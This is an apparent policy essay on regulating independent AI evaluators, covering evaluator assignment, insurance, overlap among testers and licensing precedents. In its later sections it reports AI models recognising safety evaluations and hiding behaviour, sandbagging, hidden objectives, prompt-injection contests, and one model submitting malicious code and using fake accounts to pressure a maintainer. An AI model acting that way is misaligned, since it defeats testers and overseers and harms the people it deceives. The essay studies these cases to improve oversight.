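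Politics probably mattered too. Inside Mortgage Finance's *SEC Report Reveals Doubts About Franken Credit Rating Proposal, Wants More Study* (2012) reported that most companies in the securitization market opposed the plan, although some investors and rating agencies supported it. A comment published with the Center for Financial Stability's *SEC Issues Special Report to Congress on Assigned Credit Ratings* warned that politicians might ask why particular issuers' ratings had gone up or down. In May 2013 the SEC held the public discussion its staff had recommended, and it chose not to write a rule. Kane (2020), an SEC official, described an approach that relied on internal controls, disclosure and competition and favoured no particular business model.

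In 2020 an SEC advisory subcommittee recommended a weaker version of this idea, letting bondholders ratify the agencies that issuers choose. A later draft bill in the U.S. House, the *Commercial Credit Rating Reform Act*, was stronger. It would have revived the assignment board and extended it to ordinary corporate borrowers.

The gap that the SEC's staff found is fairly easy to close in AI. Suppose a regulator assigned the evaluator Calder to the developer Northmere. Northmere could hire other evaluators too, but only Calder's report would count legally. The political objection is harder to answer, because officials who control the assignments could send a friendly evaluator to a favoured company and a hostile one to its rival. A public lottery would make such favouritism harder, though officials could still decide who qualified to enter it.

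### Insurers as verifiers

An evaluator might also be more careful if it lost money when it was wrong. *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* (Weil, 2026) proposes requiring frontier developers to carry liability insurance and having the insurers do the work that other proposals give to IVOs. Insurers would pay more in claims if they underestimated the risk and lose clients to cheaper rivals if they overestimated it. The government would set the minimum cover and check that insurers could pay, but wouldn't have to judge which models were safe.

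Weil, a law professor, takes the idea partly from Underwriters Laboratories (UL), the American product-testing company that supporters of IVOs often cite as a model. UL began in 1894 as the Underwriters' Electrical Bureau, backed by fire insurers who needed honest assessments of electrical equipment because they paid when buildings burned down. Manufacturers now pay for UL's tests. Weil thinks this still works because the buyers of a product are usually the people it might hurt, so they want strict testing. But when an AI model breaks into a company's network, the victims may have no dealings with the model's developer.

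The other example is the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which American car insurers fund. It rates cars on how well they avoid hitting pedestrians, and insurers want those ratings to be accurate because they pay for the injuries.

Under Weil's plan, the developer would still choose and pay the insurer, but the insurer could choose the evaluator. The evaluator would then have a client that wants an accurate assessment. But when insurers compete, the one that most underestimates a developer's risk will tend to offer the lowest price and win the contract. It should learn from its losses if they are frequent, but with only about five frontier developers to insure, it could go years without a large claim by luck.

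Extreme losses are the biggest problem. An insurer never pays more than the policy's limit or its own capital, so its expected cost from a catastrophe is

p × min(L, K),

where p is the probability of the catastrophe, L is the loss and K is the most the insurer can pay. Weil cites an estimate that COVID-19 cost the United States $16 trillion. Suppose an AI model had a 0.1% chance each year of causing a loss that large, and the insurer could pay $10 billion. The expected loss to the public would be $16 billion a year, but the insurer's expected cost would be only $10 million. Halving the risk would be worth $8 billion a year to the public and $5 million to the insurer, which would have little reason to pay for expensive tests.

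Weil accepts that such risks are unlikely to affect premiums and that, for them, the insurer would have no more at stake than a paid auditor. The essay offers several remedies:

- Insurers would have to disclose their risk assessments and would be liable for false ones, and public oversight would continue for the risks that premiums don't cover.
- All frontier developers would share the cost of a catastrophe that one of them caused, as American nuclear operators do after a reactor accident.
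- The government would cover part of the largest losses, as it does for terrorism.
- Courts would award punitive damages after near misses, set high enough to reflect the catastrophe that nearly happened.

Weil also argues that many precautions against ordinary losses, such as better containment and protection against model theft, would reduce the chance of a catastrophe too.

Shared liability is probably the most useful of these for evaluation, because it would give each developer a reason to care whether its rivals' tests were any good. Damages for near misses would also help, but only if somebody noticed and reported the near miss. A government guarantee would help victims more than it would improve testing, since an insurer has less reason to be careful with losses that taxpayers cover. It may also be very hard to prove that an assessment of a rare catastrophe was false.

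Ordinary and extreme risks partly overlap. An insurer that covers data leaks will want good containment, which might also stop a model from escaping human control. But the insurer may have no commercial reason to check whether a model is hiding its abilities from testers. Insurers therefore look like promising evaluators for common, costly failures, but somebody else would have to pay for tests of the worst ones.

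### Testing assignment on AI evaluators

The White House accord leaves each developer to hire its own auditor. In *Schellman CEO*, an opinion piece in *Fortune*, Desai (2026) objects that the accord doesn't define who qualifies, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. A firm could help design a developer's safety controls and then audit them. Desai runs a company that sells AI audits and would gain from rules that favour established auditors, but the criticism is fair. Desai asks for minimum qualifications, disclosure and quality reviews, but Gujarat had qualification rules on paper and still didn't get honest audits.

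The fee rule in the July version of the FRONTIER Act would also let the developer choose its evaluator. But AI evaluators may be much more honest than Gujarat's auditors were. METR has published findings unfavorable to Anthropic, and nobody has shown that evaluators invent results. They might instead agree to a narrow scope, stop testing early or describe an ambiguous result favorably.

A trial could measure whether assigning evaluators reduces these problems. Regulators would let developers choose the evaluator for some tests and draw one at random for others, from a pool qualified in the relevant field, so that a biosecurity laboratory doesn't have to test hacking. Each assignment might last several years, as Duflo and colleagues suggest for complicated audits, because evaluators need time to learn a company's systems. The same evaluators should work under both arrangements, as some did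 in Gujarat.

The trial would need back-checks in both groups. A second team, perhaps from a safety institute, would repeat a random sample of tests on the same saved version of the model, with the same token budget. For each test, the error would be

Δ = (reported score − back-check score) / σ,

where σ is the standard deviation of the back-check scores. On a test of dangerous abilities, a Δ consistently below zero would mean that evaluators were making models look safer than they were. If Δ was lower where developers had chosen the evaluator, that would be evidence of bias.

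A back-check of scores wouldn't detect a test that the evaluator never ran, so the trial would also have to record which risks each evaluator examined, how long it had and what access it got. Otherwise developers could give less help to the evaluators they hadn't chosen, and the trial wouldn't detect it. Somebody would also have to test the released models months later to see whether developers had fixed more of the models' faults, just as the researchers in Gujarat went back to measure pollution.

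Such a trial may be feasible if the unit is a test of one risk in one model, because there are far more such tests than developers. By the usual statistical standards, detecting an improvement as large as Gujarat's, from 29% false passes to about 5%, would take about 40 back-checked tests in each group. Detecting a fall from 10% to 5% would take about 435 per group. Tests of the same developer's models tend to have similar results, which would raise both numbers.

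Gujarat's researchers had to change the fee, the back-checks and who picked the evaluator all at once. With enough tests, regulators could also change only who picks the evaluator, keeping the fee and the back-checks the same in both groups.

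## How many failures additional evaluators find

A regulator that assigns evaluators still has to decide how many should examine each model. A second evaluator adds less the more its findings overlap with the first one's.

### Evaluators who think alike

Suppose that each evaluator has the same probability p of finding any given failure mode, and that one evaluator's success tells us nothing about another's. The chance that all n evaluators miss the failure is (1 − p)ⁿ, so together they can expect to find

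coverage = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If p is 0.3, one evaluator finds 30% of the failure modes, two find 51% and five find 83%. The second evaluator adds 21 percentage points, but the fifth adds only 7.

Subtle failures are much harder to find. If each evaluator has an independent 5% chance of finding a given failure, five evaluators would find only 23% of such failures on average, and finding 90% would take 45 evaluators. Giving the same five evaluators better access or more time might help more than hiring others, since they would find 83% if each one's chance rose to 30%.

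Real evaluators are rarely independent in this sense. Many use the same benchmarks and learned the subject from the same people. Suppose that half of the failure modes involve hacking and half involve emotional harm to users, and that each evaluator has a 0.55 probability of finding any given hacking failure but only a 0.05 probability of finding any given emotional one. Each evaluator still finds 30% of the failure modes on average, but five together find only 60%, because they keep finding the same hacking failures.

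If one of these evaluators is paired with another that has the opposite strengths, then for each failure mode, one has a 0.55 chance of finding it and the other has a 0.05 chance. The pair therefore finds 1 − 0.45 × 0.95, or 57%, of the failure modes. It would take four hacking specialists to find as many.

| Number of evaluators | Independent | All with the same strengths | Split between opposite strengths |
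|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| 2 | 51% | 45% | 57% |
| 4 | 76% | 57% | 82% |
| 5 | 83% | 60% | 87% |
| 10 | 97% | 70% | 99% |

These probabilities are invented, and no two real evaluators would be such neat opposites. Still, the example suggests that a difference in method can matter more than the number of evaluators. If a regulator made every licensed evaluator use the same approved tests, it could compare their results more easily, but the evaluators would probably miss more of the same failures.

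### Estimating what nobody has found

Some overlap is useful, because it gives a rough idea of how many failures remain. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking the fish in one catch and counting how many marked ones turn up in the next, a method called capture-recapture. Suppose that Calder finds 20 failures in Northmere's model, and a second firm, Orrin, finds 15, including six of Calder's. Orrin has found 30% of the failures that Calder found. If Orrin also found 30% of all the failures, the total must be about

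N = (n₁ × n₂) / m = (20 × 15) / 6 = 50,

where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers that each firm found and m is the number in common. The firms know of 29 different failures between them, so about 21 remain.

A sole evaluator can't make this estimate. If only Calder tests the model, the regulator has no way to tell whether the 20 failures it finds are nearly all of the model's failures or a small fraction of them.

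The estimate is fairly rough even with two evaluators. It would be 75 if the firms had four failures in common and about 38 if they had eight. Somebody also has to decide whether two reports describe the same failure, which could easily change the number in common by one or two.

Shared blind spots make the estimate too low. Suppose two of the hacking specialists test a model that has 100 failures. Each would find about 30, including about 15 that both found, so the estimated total would be 60. Together they would know of 45 failures and conclude that about 15 remained, when 55 did. Two evaluators with opposite strengths would have only about three failures in common, and their estimate would be far too high, at about 300. A regulator that chose very different evaluators would therefore find more failures but estimate the number remaining less accurately. It might do better by using pairs,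 such as two biosecurity laboratories and two hacking teams, and making a separate estimate for each field.

### Websites, missile software and bug bounties

Researchers in other fields have measured how much different evaluators' findings overlap. In 2003, 17 teams separately evaluated the Hotel Penn's website. Nine teams ran usability tests, and the other eight used expert reviews. According to A List Apart, a magazine for web designers, the teams reported 340 different problems. Of these, 205 (60%) were reported by only one team, and just nine were reported by more than half of the teams. Some of the 205 may have been trivial or mistaken, since nobody had a complete list of the site's real problems to check them against.

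The teams' different methods could explain some of the disagreement, but people also disagree when they see the same evidence. Rolf Molich, a usability specialist, describes a later study in which 35 professionals watched the same five videos of people using a car rental website. Together they found more than 200 problems, but different people mostly found different ones. They often disagreed about how serious a problem was.

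Both studies suggest that an extra evaluator will usually find something new, but an experiment with computer programs gives more reason to worry about shared mistakes. Engineers had hoped to make critical software more reliable by having several teams write the same program separately and letting the majority decide each answer. This works best if the programs rarely fail on the same input. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested the idea with 27 programs that students at two universities had written from one specification. Each program had to decide from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor.

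The researchers ran every program on a million test cases. Six programs never failed, and even the worst gave the right answer 99% of the time. Their statistics imply that if the errors had been independent, two or more programs would have failed on the same case about 126 times. This happened 1,255 times, and in two cases eight programs failed together. Students at different universities made the same mistakes. For example, more than one overlooked the same possibility when checking whether three points lay on a straight line. Knight and Leveson thought that some parts of a problem might be harder than others for everyone.

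Supporters of the technique criticised the experiment, and the researchers defended it in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. They had concluded only that the method might be less reliable than the theory of independent errors predicts, not that writing several versions was useless. Writing a program is also different from looking for faults in one. The result doesn't contradict the website studies. A website has many ordinary problems and each team notices a few, whereas these programs had already passed 200 tests and their remaining errors were mostly obscure. AI evaluators may likewise report different ordinary failures and all miss the ones that are hardest to find.

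Bug bounties, in which companies pay outsiders for reporting security flaws, involve much larger groups. Maillart, Zhao and colleagues (2016) studied 35 of these programmes in *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?*. A programme with twice as many researchers typically had about 2.1 times as many rewarded bugs. No single researcher found most of the bugs in a programme, and each had much more difficulty finding another after the first few.

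The bug bounty results look better than the coverage formula predicts, since in the formula each new evaluator adds less than the one before. One likely reason is that large, popular products attract more researchers and also have more bugs. Another is that if p, the chance that one evaluator finds a given failure, is tiny, coverage with n evaluators is close to n × p and hardly levels off until n is very large. Bug bounties therefore support using many testers when each can find only a small share of the failures, but they don't show that doubling the testers on one product would double its known bugs.

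Most discoveries came soon after a programme launched. By the sixteenth week, the typical weekly rate had fallen to about a third of that in the first week. Researchers also moved on, and existing programmes received fewer reports in months when new ones opened. Outside testers of AI may similarly lose interest in a model as soon as its successor appears, even if millions of people still use the old one. Maillart and colleagues recommend recruiting new researchers over trying to keep those who have already done well, because newcomers bring different skills. A short list of permanent evaluators would keep the same evaluators and shut out new ones.

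### How results vary between teams testing the same AI model

There is much less evidence on overlap in AI evaluation. The best-known experiment is a 2025 auditing game by Samuel Marks and colleagues, which Dillingham and colleagues describe. Four teams searched for a model's hidden objective. The three with deeper access found it, and the fourth did not.

The second and third successful teams added nothing to coverage of this failure, though they showed that the first team hadn't just been lucky. Access seems to have mattered more than the number of teams. But there was only one hidden objective, and only one team lacked deeper access, so the game can't show whether ten teams without that access would also have failed.

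In late 2024, the American, British and Singaporean government institutes compared their methods more directly by testing the same open model, Llama 3.1 405B. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) gives the scores they obtained on two public benchmarks.

| Institute | School mathematics | Reading comprehension |
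|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 89.9%, corrected to 96.2% | 77.5 |
| United Kingdom | 94.8% | 73.3 |
| United States | 96.4% | 82.7 |

The gap in mathematics came from how the institutes' software extracted the model's answers and how much it let the model write. The institutes found this by sharing their code and logs, and Singapore then corrected its score. If Singapore had been the only evaluator, it would have had much less reason to suspect a mistake. The gap in reading comprehension came from differences in the instructions given to the model rather than a mistake. The American team had spent more time writing detailed instructions that helped the model do well, while the other two had used basic ones. If a law had set a pass mark of 80, whether the model passed would have depended on which institute tested it.

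A second team can also show that the first didn't try hard enough. According to a forum post, *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, other researchers repeated some of Meta's hacking tests with better methods, and the score on one set rose from 5% to 100%. The model still wasn't dangerous, but Meta's tests had been too weak to show that.

The institutes' third joint exercise, in 2025, tested AI agents. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how the British, Australian and EU teams ran two models on two sets of hacking tasks and varied the settings one at a time. Changes to the prompts and tools made little difference overall, and one model did worse when its answers were more random. The choice of tasks mattered most. With the standard prompt, one model solved about 68% of the tasks in one set and 11% in the other. Two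 evaluators who each used a different one of these sets would have reported very different abilities for the same model.

Doubling the token limit from 2.5 million to 5 million hardly helped these models, but more capable models have improved with much larger budgets. UK AISI's summary, *International joint testing exercise*, warns that its result may not apply to more capable ones.

The exercise also tested AI models as judges, a cheap way to add evaluators. Two AI judges and human reviewers assessed whether agents had behaved safely on tasks that involved fraud or private data. On average, one judge disagreed with the humans about 23% of the time and the other about 28%, and in most languages both were more lenient than the humans. Using both judges would therefore do little to catch the unsafe behaviour that both tended to excuse.

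Nine institutes and government offices took part in this exercise, but they did not carry out nine independent evaluations. Singapore ran the main tests on fraud and private data, France and South Korea ran variations, and several of the others translated tasks and reviewed results. Adan and colleagues examined the roles of all ten members of the institutes' network in its three published exercises and found that the institutes leading each exercise also ran the models. In the coverage formula, n should count only the evaluators who could have found a failure that the others missed.

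### What thousands of testers found

Public contests have involved far more people. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a month-long competition in which almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts to get AI agents to break their rules. More than 62,000 succeeded. Each of the 22 models repeatedly committed every kind of misbehaviour the organisers had listed.

A later contest had fewer participants but a similar result. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) report 8,648 successful attacks in about 272,000 attempts by 464 people in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*. All 13 models were vulnerable, with success rates ranging from 0.5% to 8.5%. The number of successes rose steadily with the number of attempts and showed no sign of levelling off.

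This doesn't prove that adding participants keeps increasing coverage, because many successful attacks can exploit the same failure mode. The organisers removed only exact duplicates, so a participant could exploit one weakness repeatedly with slightly different wording. Some general approaches worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on several families of models. The 8,648 successes may therefore come from a much smaller number of underlying faults. The organisers had also chosen the harmful outcomes in advance, so participants weren't looking for other harms, however many people took part.

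Dziemian and colleagues say that a small number of skilled participants had a disproportionate influence on the results. A regulator that wanted a short list of such experts would first have to identify them, and an open contest is a good way to do that. It might make sense to invite everyone to the first round and then give the best performers better access.

### Second opinions in 2026

Evaluators who examine the same frontier model sometimes find the same failure. Callahan reports in *GPT-5.6 Can Game Its Safety Evaluations. The Government Cleared It Anyway* that Apollo Research, METR and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) all found evidence that GPT-5.6 thought about its safety evaluations and concealed its behaviour during them. Two of the three evaluators added no coverage on this point, but their agreement was still valuable because a developer can dismiss one surprising result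 more easily than three.

Evaluators could also all miss the same concealment, even if they can read the model's reasoning. Apollo Research cites Anthropic's analysis of its Mythos Preview model, which found signs that the model had recognised a test without writing so about eight times as often as it found written signs. Ten evaluators who saw only the written reasoning would mostly miss the same cases.

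In another case, from July 2026, Anthropic's Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project during hacking tests at UK AISI, and created fake accounts to press the project's maintainer to accept it. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) explains that the attempt did no real harm and that Anthropic carried out its own analysis. Both organisations found Mythos 5 the most aggressive of the models they tested, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). But they disagreed about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they detected the evaluation, in which case they might only have looked safer. Somebody who had read just one analysis might not have realised that the question was open. However, Anthropic made the model, so only one of the two analyses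 came from an outside evaluator.

Developers can also prevent a second evaluation by withholding a model. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) described reports in September that UK AISI would not get to test new models from either company. It was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit one.

### The costs of more evaluators

Additional evaluators will duplicate some of one another's work. If a model has 100 failure modes and each of five evaluators finds 30, they will write 150 reports. Independent evaluators would find about 83 different failures, so 67 of the reports would be repeats. Five evaluators with the same strengths would find only 60 different failures and write 90 repeats. The developer has to read every report, and Maillart and colleagues note that a surge of reports can temporarily overload a bug bounty programme. Repeats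 help confirm findings and estimate how many failures remain, but a regulator wouldn't want to pay for 90 of them.

Additional evaluators also raise more false alarms. If five evaluators each have an independent 5% chance of mistaking some harmless behaviour for a failure, the chance that at least one will do so is 23%. In an experiment in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025), one team wrongly accused all three harmless models of hiding their abilities and missed one of the two that were hiding them.

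To guard against this false alarm, it is better for a regulator to ask a second evaluator to reproduce each serious finding than to ignore any failure that only one evaluator reports. Reproducing a reported failure is usually much easier than discovering it, as long as the developer keeps the version of the model that the first evaluator tested. Ignoring failures with only one report would cut the chance of this false alarm from 23% to about 2%, but with p at 0.3 it would also cut coverage from 83% to 47%, because only one evaluator would discover many of the real failures. In the hotel study, it would have discarded 60% of the problems.

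Conflicting verdicts are harder to deal with. If one evaluator passes a model and another fails it, the developer will cite the pass and its critics will cite the failure. Sometimes the evaluators can resolve the conflict by comparing code and logs, as the three institutes did with their mathematics scores. But two competent teams can differ for defensible reasons, as the reviewers of Medtronic's data did. The professionals who watched the same videos also couldn't agree on which problems were serious. A regulator in this position needs staff who can understand both reports, and a rule for what happens to the model until the disagreement is resolved.

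## Whether a government can discipline evaluators it cannot replace

A government can threaten to withdraw the licence of an evaluator that does bad work. The threat is less convincing if no other evaluator could take over its clients, because those clients might then be unable to get an evaluation the law requires.

Suppose that five developers each need two assessments a year, and that Calder and Orrin, the only licensed evaluators, can do six each. If the regulator closes Calder, Orrin can do only six of the ten assessments. Six evaluators that could do two each would have the same total capacity, but the regulator could close any one of them and the other five could still do all ten. In general, a regulator can afford to close its largest evaluator if

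C − c ≥ D,

where C is the total capacity, c is the largest evaluator's capacity and D is the number of assessments that developers need.

Calder can make this calculation too. Suppose it could save $1 million by skimping on its tests, the regulator has a 50% chance of noticing, and the licence is worth $10 million. Calder then expects to gain by skimping if it thinks it would lose its licence less than one time in five when the regulator notices. A regulator that cannot replace Calder might not revoke the licence even that often.

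### Accounting after Arthur Andersen

In 2001 five accounting firms audited nearly all of America's largest companies. One of them, Arthur Andersen, audited Enron, an energy company that had hidden large debts and collapsed that December. Andersen's staff had shredded Enron documents, and in March 2002 the Justice Department charged the whole firm with obstructing justice. A jury convicted it in June, and by the end of August it had stopped auditing public companies. In 2005 the Supreme Court unanimously overturned the conviction because the trial judge had instructed the jury wrongly, but by then little of the firm remained.

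Andersen's clients coped fairly well. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, found in 2003 that nearly nine in ten of the former clients it traced had moved to one of the four remaining big firms. Many of Andersen's partners and staff had also joined these firms, so much of the capacity to do audits survived. But the four firms now audited 78% of American public companies, and these clients accounted for 99% of all public companies' sales.

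In 2005 KPMG, one of the Big Four accounting firms, admitted that it had helped rich clients evade about $2.5 billion in tax through fraudulent shelters. The Justice Department agreed to drop the charge against the firm if it paid $456 million, gave up part of its tax business and accepted an outside monitor. The department still prosecuted several individuals. Attorney General Alberto Gonzales explained that convicting an organisation could hurt innocent workers and even the national economy. The shortage of large audit firms may not have been the only reason for this leniency, because Andersen's collapse had also cost thousands of blameless employees their jobs.

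Losing KPMG would have reduced the four largest audit firms to three, and some large companies would have had even fewer to choose from, because a firm can't audit a company for which it does certain kinds of consulting. Even with all four operating, 82% of large companies in a 2008 GAO study said they had three or fewer firms to choose from. AI developers could also have fewer evaluators to choose from if evaluators advise them on safety.

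In 2019, 14 years after the settlement, the SEC fined KPMG $50 million, partly because staff had used stolen information to learn which audits inspectors would examine and had improved the paperwork for them beforehand. This was a different kind of misconduct by mostly different people, so it's weak evidence that the 2005 penalty was too light. But KPMG again kept its right to audit public companies.

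The SEC has been much tougher on a firm that was easy to replace. In May 2024 it permanently barred BF Borgers, a Colorado firm with mostly small clients, for systematic failures in work that companies had used in more than 1,500 filings. The clients had to find new auditors quickly. Borgers's misconduct was extreme, so the two cases don't prove that size protected KPMG, but the SEC could bar Borgers without worrying about who would audit America's largest companies.

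### Medical-device certifiers in Europe

In the European Union, private certifiers called notified bodies check most higher-risk medical devices before sale. The manufacturer chooses and pays the certifier, and national governments approve and supervise it.

Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company, filled breast implants with cheap industrial silicone. TÜV Rheinland, a German certifier, had audited PIP's quality system since 1997, but it announced its visits, and PIP's staff hid the evidence before the auditors arrived. French inspectors discovered the fraud in 2010, by which time roughly 300,000 women worldwide had received the implants. TÜV Rheinland said PIP had deceived it, but a French appeal court found it negligent in 2021. TÜV Rheinland has nevertheless remained a notified body, including under the stricter rules that followed.

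The first of those rules, from 2013, required certifiers to make unannounced visits, and teams from several countries began to reassess the certifiers. The number of notified bodies for medical devices fell from about 80 to fewer than 60. Then a 2017 regulation required every certifier to apply again and manufacturers to provide more clinical evidence. Only about 20 certifiers had qualified when the regulation took full effect in May 2021, a year late because of the pandemic.

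More than 20,000 certificates issued under the old rules were due to expire by May 2024. By October 2022, manufacturers had submitted 8,120 applications under the new rules, and the certifiers had issued 1,990 certificates. Getting one often took more than a year, and hospitals risked losing devices that nobody had found unsafe. In March 2023 the EU postponed the deadline to the end of 2027 for the highest-risk devices and the end of 2028 for most others, if manufacturers met certain conditions.

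The number of certifiers had recovered to about 50 by 2025. That December the European Commission proposed simpler rules, which would remove the usual five-year limit on certificates. In late 2026, manufacturers can still sell some devices under certificates from before the 2017 regulation, more than 16 years after inspectors discovered PIP's fraud.

The shortage of certifiers explains only part of the delay, because the new rules also created more work per device and many manufacturers applied late. Still, the EU removed weak certifiers and raised the workload at about the same time, then had to postpone its deadlines. A government that licenses AI evaluators could avoid some of this delay by making sure enough evaluators qualify before it makes evaluation compulsory.

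### How American product testing opened up

The closest precedent for a law that names particular evaluators comes from American workplace safety. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) required independent tests of some equipment, and its rules named two laboratories that could do them, Underwriters Laboratories (UL) and Factory Mutual (FM).

When OSHA finally removed the names of UL and FM from its rules, it listed 23 provisions that contained them (Federal Register, 1988). Thirteen mentioned no other laboratory. For example, a truck carrying explosives could use only fire extinguishers that UL or FM had approved. The other ten also referred to a "nationally recognized testing laboratory", but OSHA had never defined the term, so a newcomer had no clear way to qualify, as with the SEC's early list of rating agencies.

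MET, a small laboratory in Baltimore, first applied to OSHA in 1974. According to Compliance Engineering Magazine's *Lenny and Goliath* (1995), an article sympathetic to MET, OSHA had published an application procedure the year before but never used it. The Federal Trade Commission complained in 1976 and 1977, and OSHA's head replied that a fair solution was possible within months.

Nothing happened, and MET sued in 1982. OSHA settled the next year, promising to delete the names and create a working procedure. In January 1984 it admitted that its rules had set up an "OSHA-sponsored equipment testing duopoly", and possibly a monopoly for equipment that only one of the two laboratories tested. It then missed the settlement deadline. MET sued again in 1987, and an irritated judge gave OSHA 120 days to finish the rule.

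Neither UL nor FM had defended its place in OSHA's rules. According to the Federal Register, UL's representative told the agency's hearing, "We don't want to be singled out, named. Take it out." FM's representative said that many other laboratories were qualified. The only comment opposing the deletion of the names came from a contractors' group, which thought the existing system worked well and that a change might confuse people who relied on familiar labels.

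The new rule let any laboratory apply if it met four conditions:

- It had the staff, equipment and procedures to test the products concerned.
- It checked products after approval, including through factory inspections where necessary.
- It was completely independent of the manufacturers, sellers and employers affected.
- It could produce unbiased reports and handle complaints fairly.

A laboratory could qualify for a single product, such as safety cans for fuel, so it didn't have to match UL's whole range. The public could comment on each application. MET applied in April 1988 and gained recognition on May 16, 1989, according to OSHA's *MET Laboratories, Inc., Renewal and Expansion of Recognition* (2002).

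Newcomers also benefited from shared test standards. By 2002 OSHA recognised MET for testing against 102 standards, all but two of them UL standards, so MET could offer the same tests as UL, its much larger rival. AI evaluators are harder to replace because they often write their own tests and keep them secret so that developers can't train models to pass them. A regulator could keep confidential copies of each evaluator's tests and give them to a replacement, but the replacement would still need people who could run them well.

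### A giant on an open list

OSHA had opened the list, but it still couldn't easily do without UL. The 1988 rule gave UL and FM temporary recognition for five years, which, according to Compliance Engineering Magazine, exempted them from requirements that applied to everyone else. UL could adopt new test standards and open new sites freely, while MET needed OSHA's approval for each, which could take months or years. When the five years ended in 1993, UL kept its status while OSHA considered its application, so MET sued a third time.

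In the meantime OSHA had inspected UL. OSHA's lead auditor wrote that several of UL's programmes appeared to go beyond what OSHA allowed, because they relied on manufacturers to do some of the testing. UL held at least 80% of the market for certifying electrical appliances and similar equipment. The other laboratories would together have had to do about five times as much work to replace it. The magazine concluded that closing UL was "hardly an option".

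UL had arguably broken OSHA's rules. But in March 1995, a month after a judge ordered OSHA to decide quickly, the agency issued a new interpretation of its rule that allowed most of what UL was doing. It renewed UL's recognition in June.

That may have been a reasonable decision. Nobody had shown that the programmes made products dangerous, and OSHA's *Underwriters Laboratories Incorporated* (1995) describes real safeguards. In the most widely used programme, UL first checked the manufacturer's laboratory and staff, then repeated some of the tests at times the manufacturer couldn't predict. UL also kept the final decision on whether a product could carry its mark. OSHA applied the new interpretation to everybody, and MET later used the same kinds of programme. But a regulator that depends too heavily on its main evaluator to reject it will be tempted to approve whatever that evaluator does,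 and the next shortcut it approves may be harmful.

About 20 laboratories now have OSHA's recognition. In 1995 the magazine reported lower prices and shorter waits, which is good evidence that MET and the others offered useful competition. The effect on safety is much less clear. Workplace deaths from electric shock have roughly halved since the early 1990s, but many of them involve power lines and wiring that these laboratories never test. No published study seems to compare the failure rates of products that different laboratories approved, before and after the change. In 1988 OSHA said it might later test approved products itself to check each laboratory's work. An AI regulator should probably do this from the beginning, since manufacturers still choose their laboratories and the New York garages showed the risk of letting clients choose.

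### Revocation in AI laws

Connecticut's commissioner of consumer protection can suspend or revoke an organization's approval under the state's pilot. Developers take part voluntarily, so removing the only approved organization wouldn't put any of them in breach of the law. They would only lose the chance to get a new verification for use in court. The state can therefore be strict, although it might hesitate to remove the only approved organization because doing so would make the pilot look bad.

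The risk is greater when evaluation is compulsory. The July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which its sponsor has since revised, would have required the new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security to write licensing rules for IVOs. The rules had to list findings that would compel the Under Secretary to revoke a licence. These included:

- The IVO's plan was materially misleading, or the IVO had seriously departed from it.
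- A change had compromised the IVO's independence from the AI industry.
- New technology had made its methods obsolete.
- Models it had verified failed to keep catastrophic risk acceptably low.

An IVO could escape the last of these by showing that it had reported the problem and recommended an adequate fix, and that the developer had failed to carry it out. This exception is sensible because it rewards IVOs for putting problems in writing. But compulsory revocation could backfire, because officials would have a strong reason not to find an IVO's methods obsolete if that meant closing the only IVO that could examine biological risks.

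The duty to hire an IVO would have begun a year after the Under Secretary first licensed one "with capacity to accept an engagement". This is better than the European approach of setting a date and hoping that enough certifiers qualify. But an IVO with room for only one client would have started the one-year countdown for every developer in the top tier, which *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* puts at roughly five companies. The text also didn't suspend the duty if an IVO later lost its licence. A developer that couldn't find another one might then have faced fines of up to $1 million a day through no fault of its own, so it would have lobbied hard to keep its evaluator licensed.

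The bill would also have required GAO to report to Congress every year on how many IVOs there were, whether they could meet demand, what kept new ones out and how independent they were of the industry. These reports would have helped Congress notice a shortage early, but they might not have led to action. In 2008, GAO described the concentration in accounting and concluded that it didn't call for immediate action, and the same four firms still dominate large audits. Monitoring would do more if a bad result triggered a response, such as public money to train new evaluators or a delay in the duty to hire evaluators.

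Even with enough IVOs, the licensing office might not have been able to gather a case against one. The July text created the Under Secretary's post in a single line of definitions and provided no dedicated budget or special hiring powers. It also dropped the earlier draft's funding for CAISI and freedom to pay experts more. The office's fees from developers could cover only the cost of registering them. Yet the office would have had 180 days to write rules for IVOs and for developers' safety frameworks, and would then have had to license the IVOs and read a stream of reports.

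OSHA's experience suggests that slow decisions weaken even routine checks. MET applied to renew its recognition in August 1993, and OSHA granted the renewal in November 1996. A five-year licence should give a regulator a regular opportunity to turn away an evaluator whose work has declined, but it doesn't if the regulator takes three years to decide on a renewal.

### Penalties short of revocation

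Supporters of a short list can reply that regulators rarely need to close an evaluator. A regulator with several smaller penalties could punish bad work without depriving developers of an evaluator they need, and evaluators would have more reason to expect it to act.

Fines are the simplest penalty. To deter Calder from skimping, a fine must exceed the gain from skimping divided by the chance of getting caught. In the earlier example, that is $1 million divided by 0.5, or $2 million. A large audit firm could easily pay this, but it might bankrupt a small nonprofit, closing it just as revocation would. An evaluator without competitors could also recover the money by raising its fees. Fining the people responsible, or banning them from working as evaluators, would avoid both problems.

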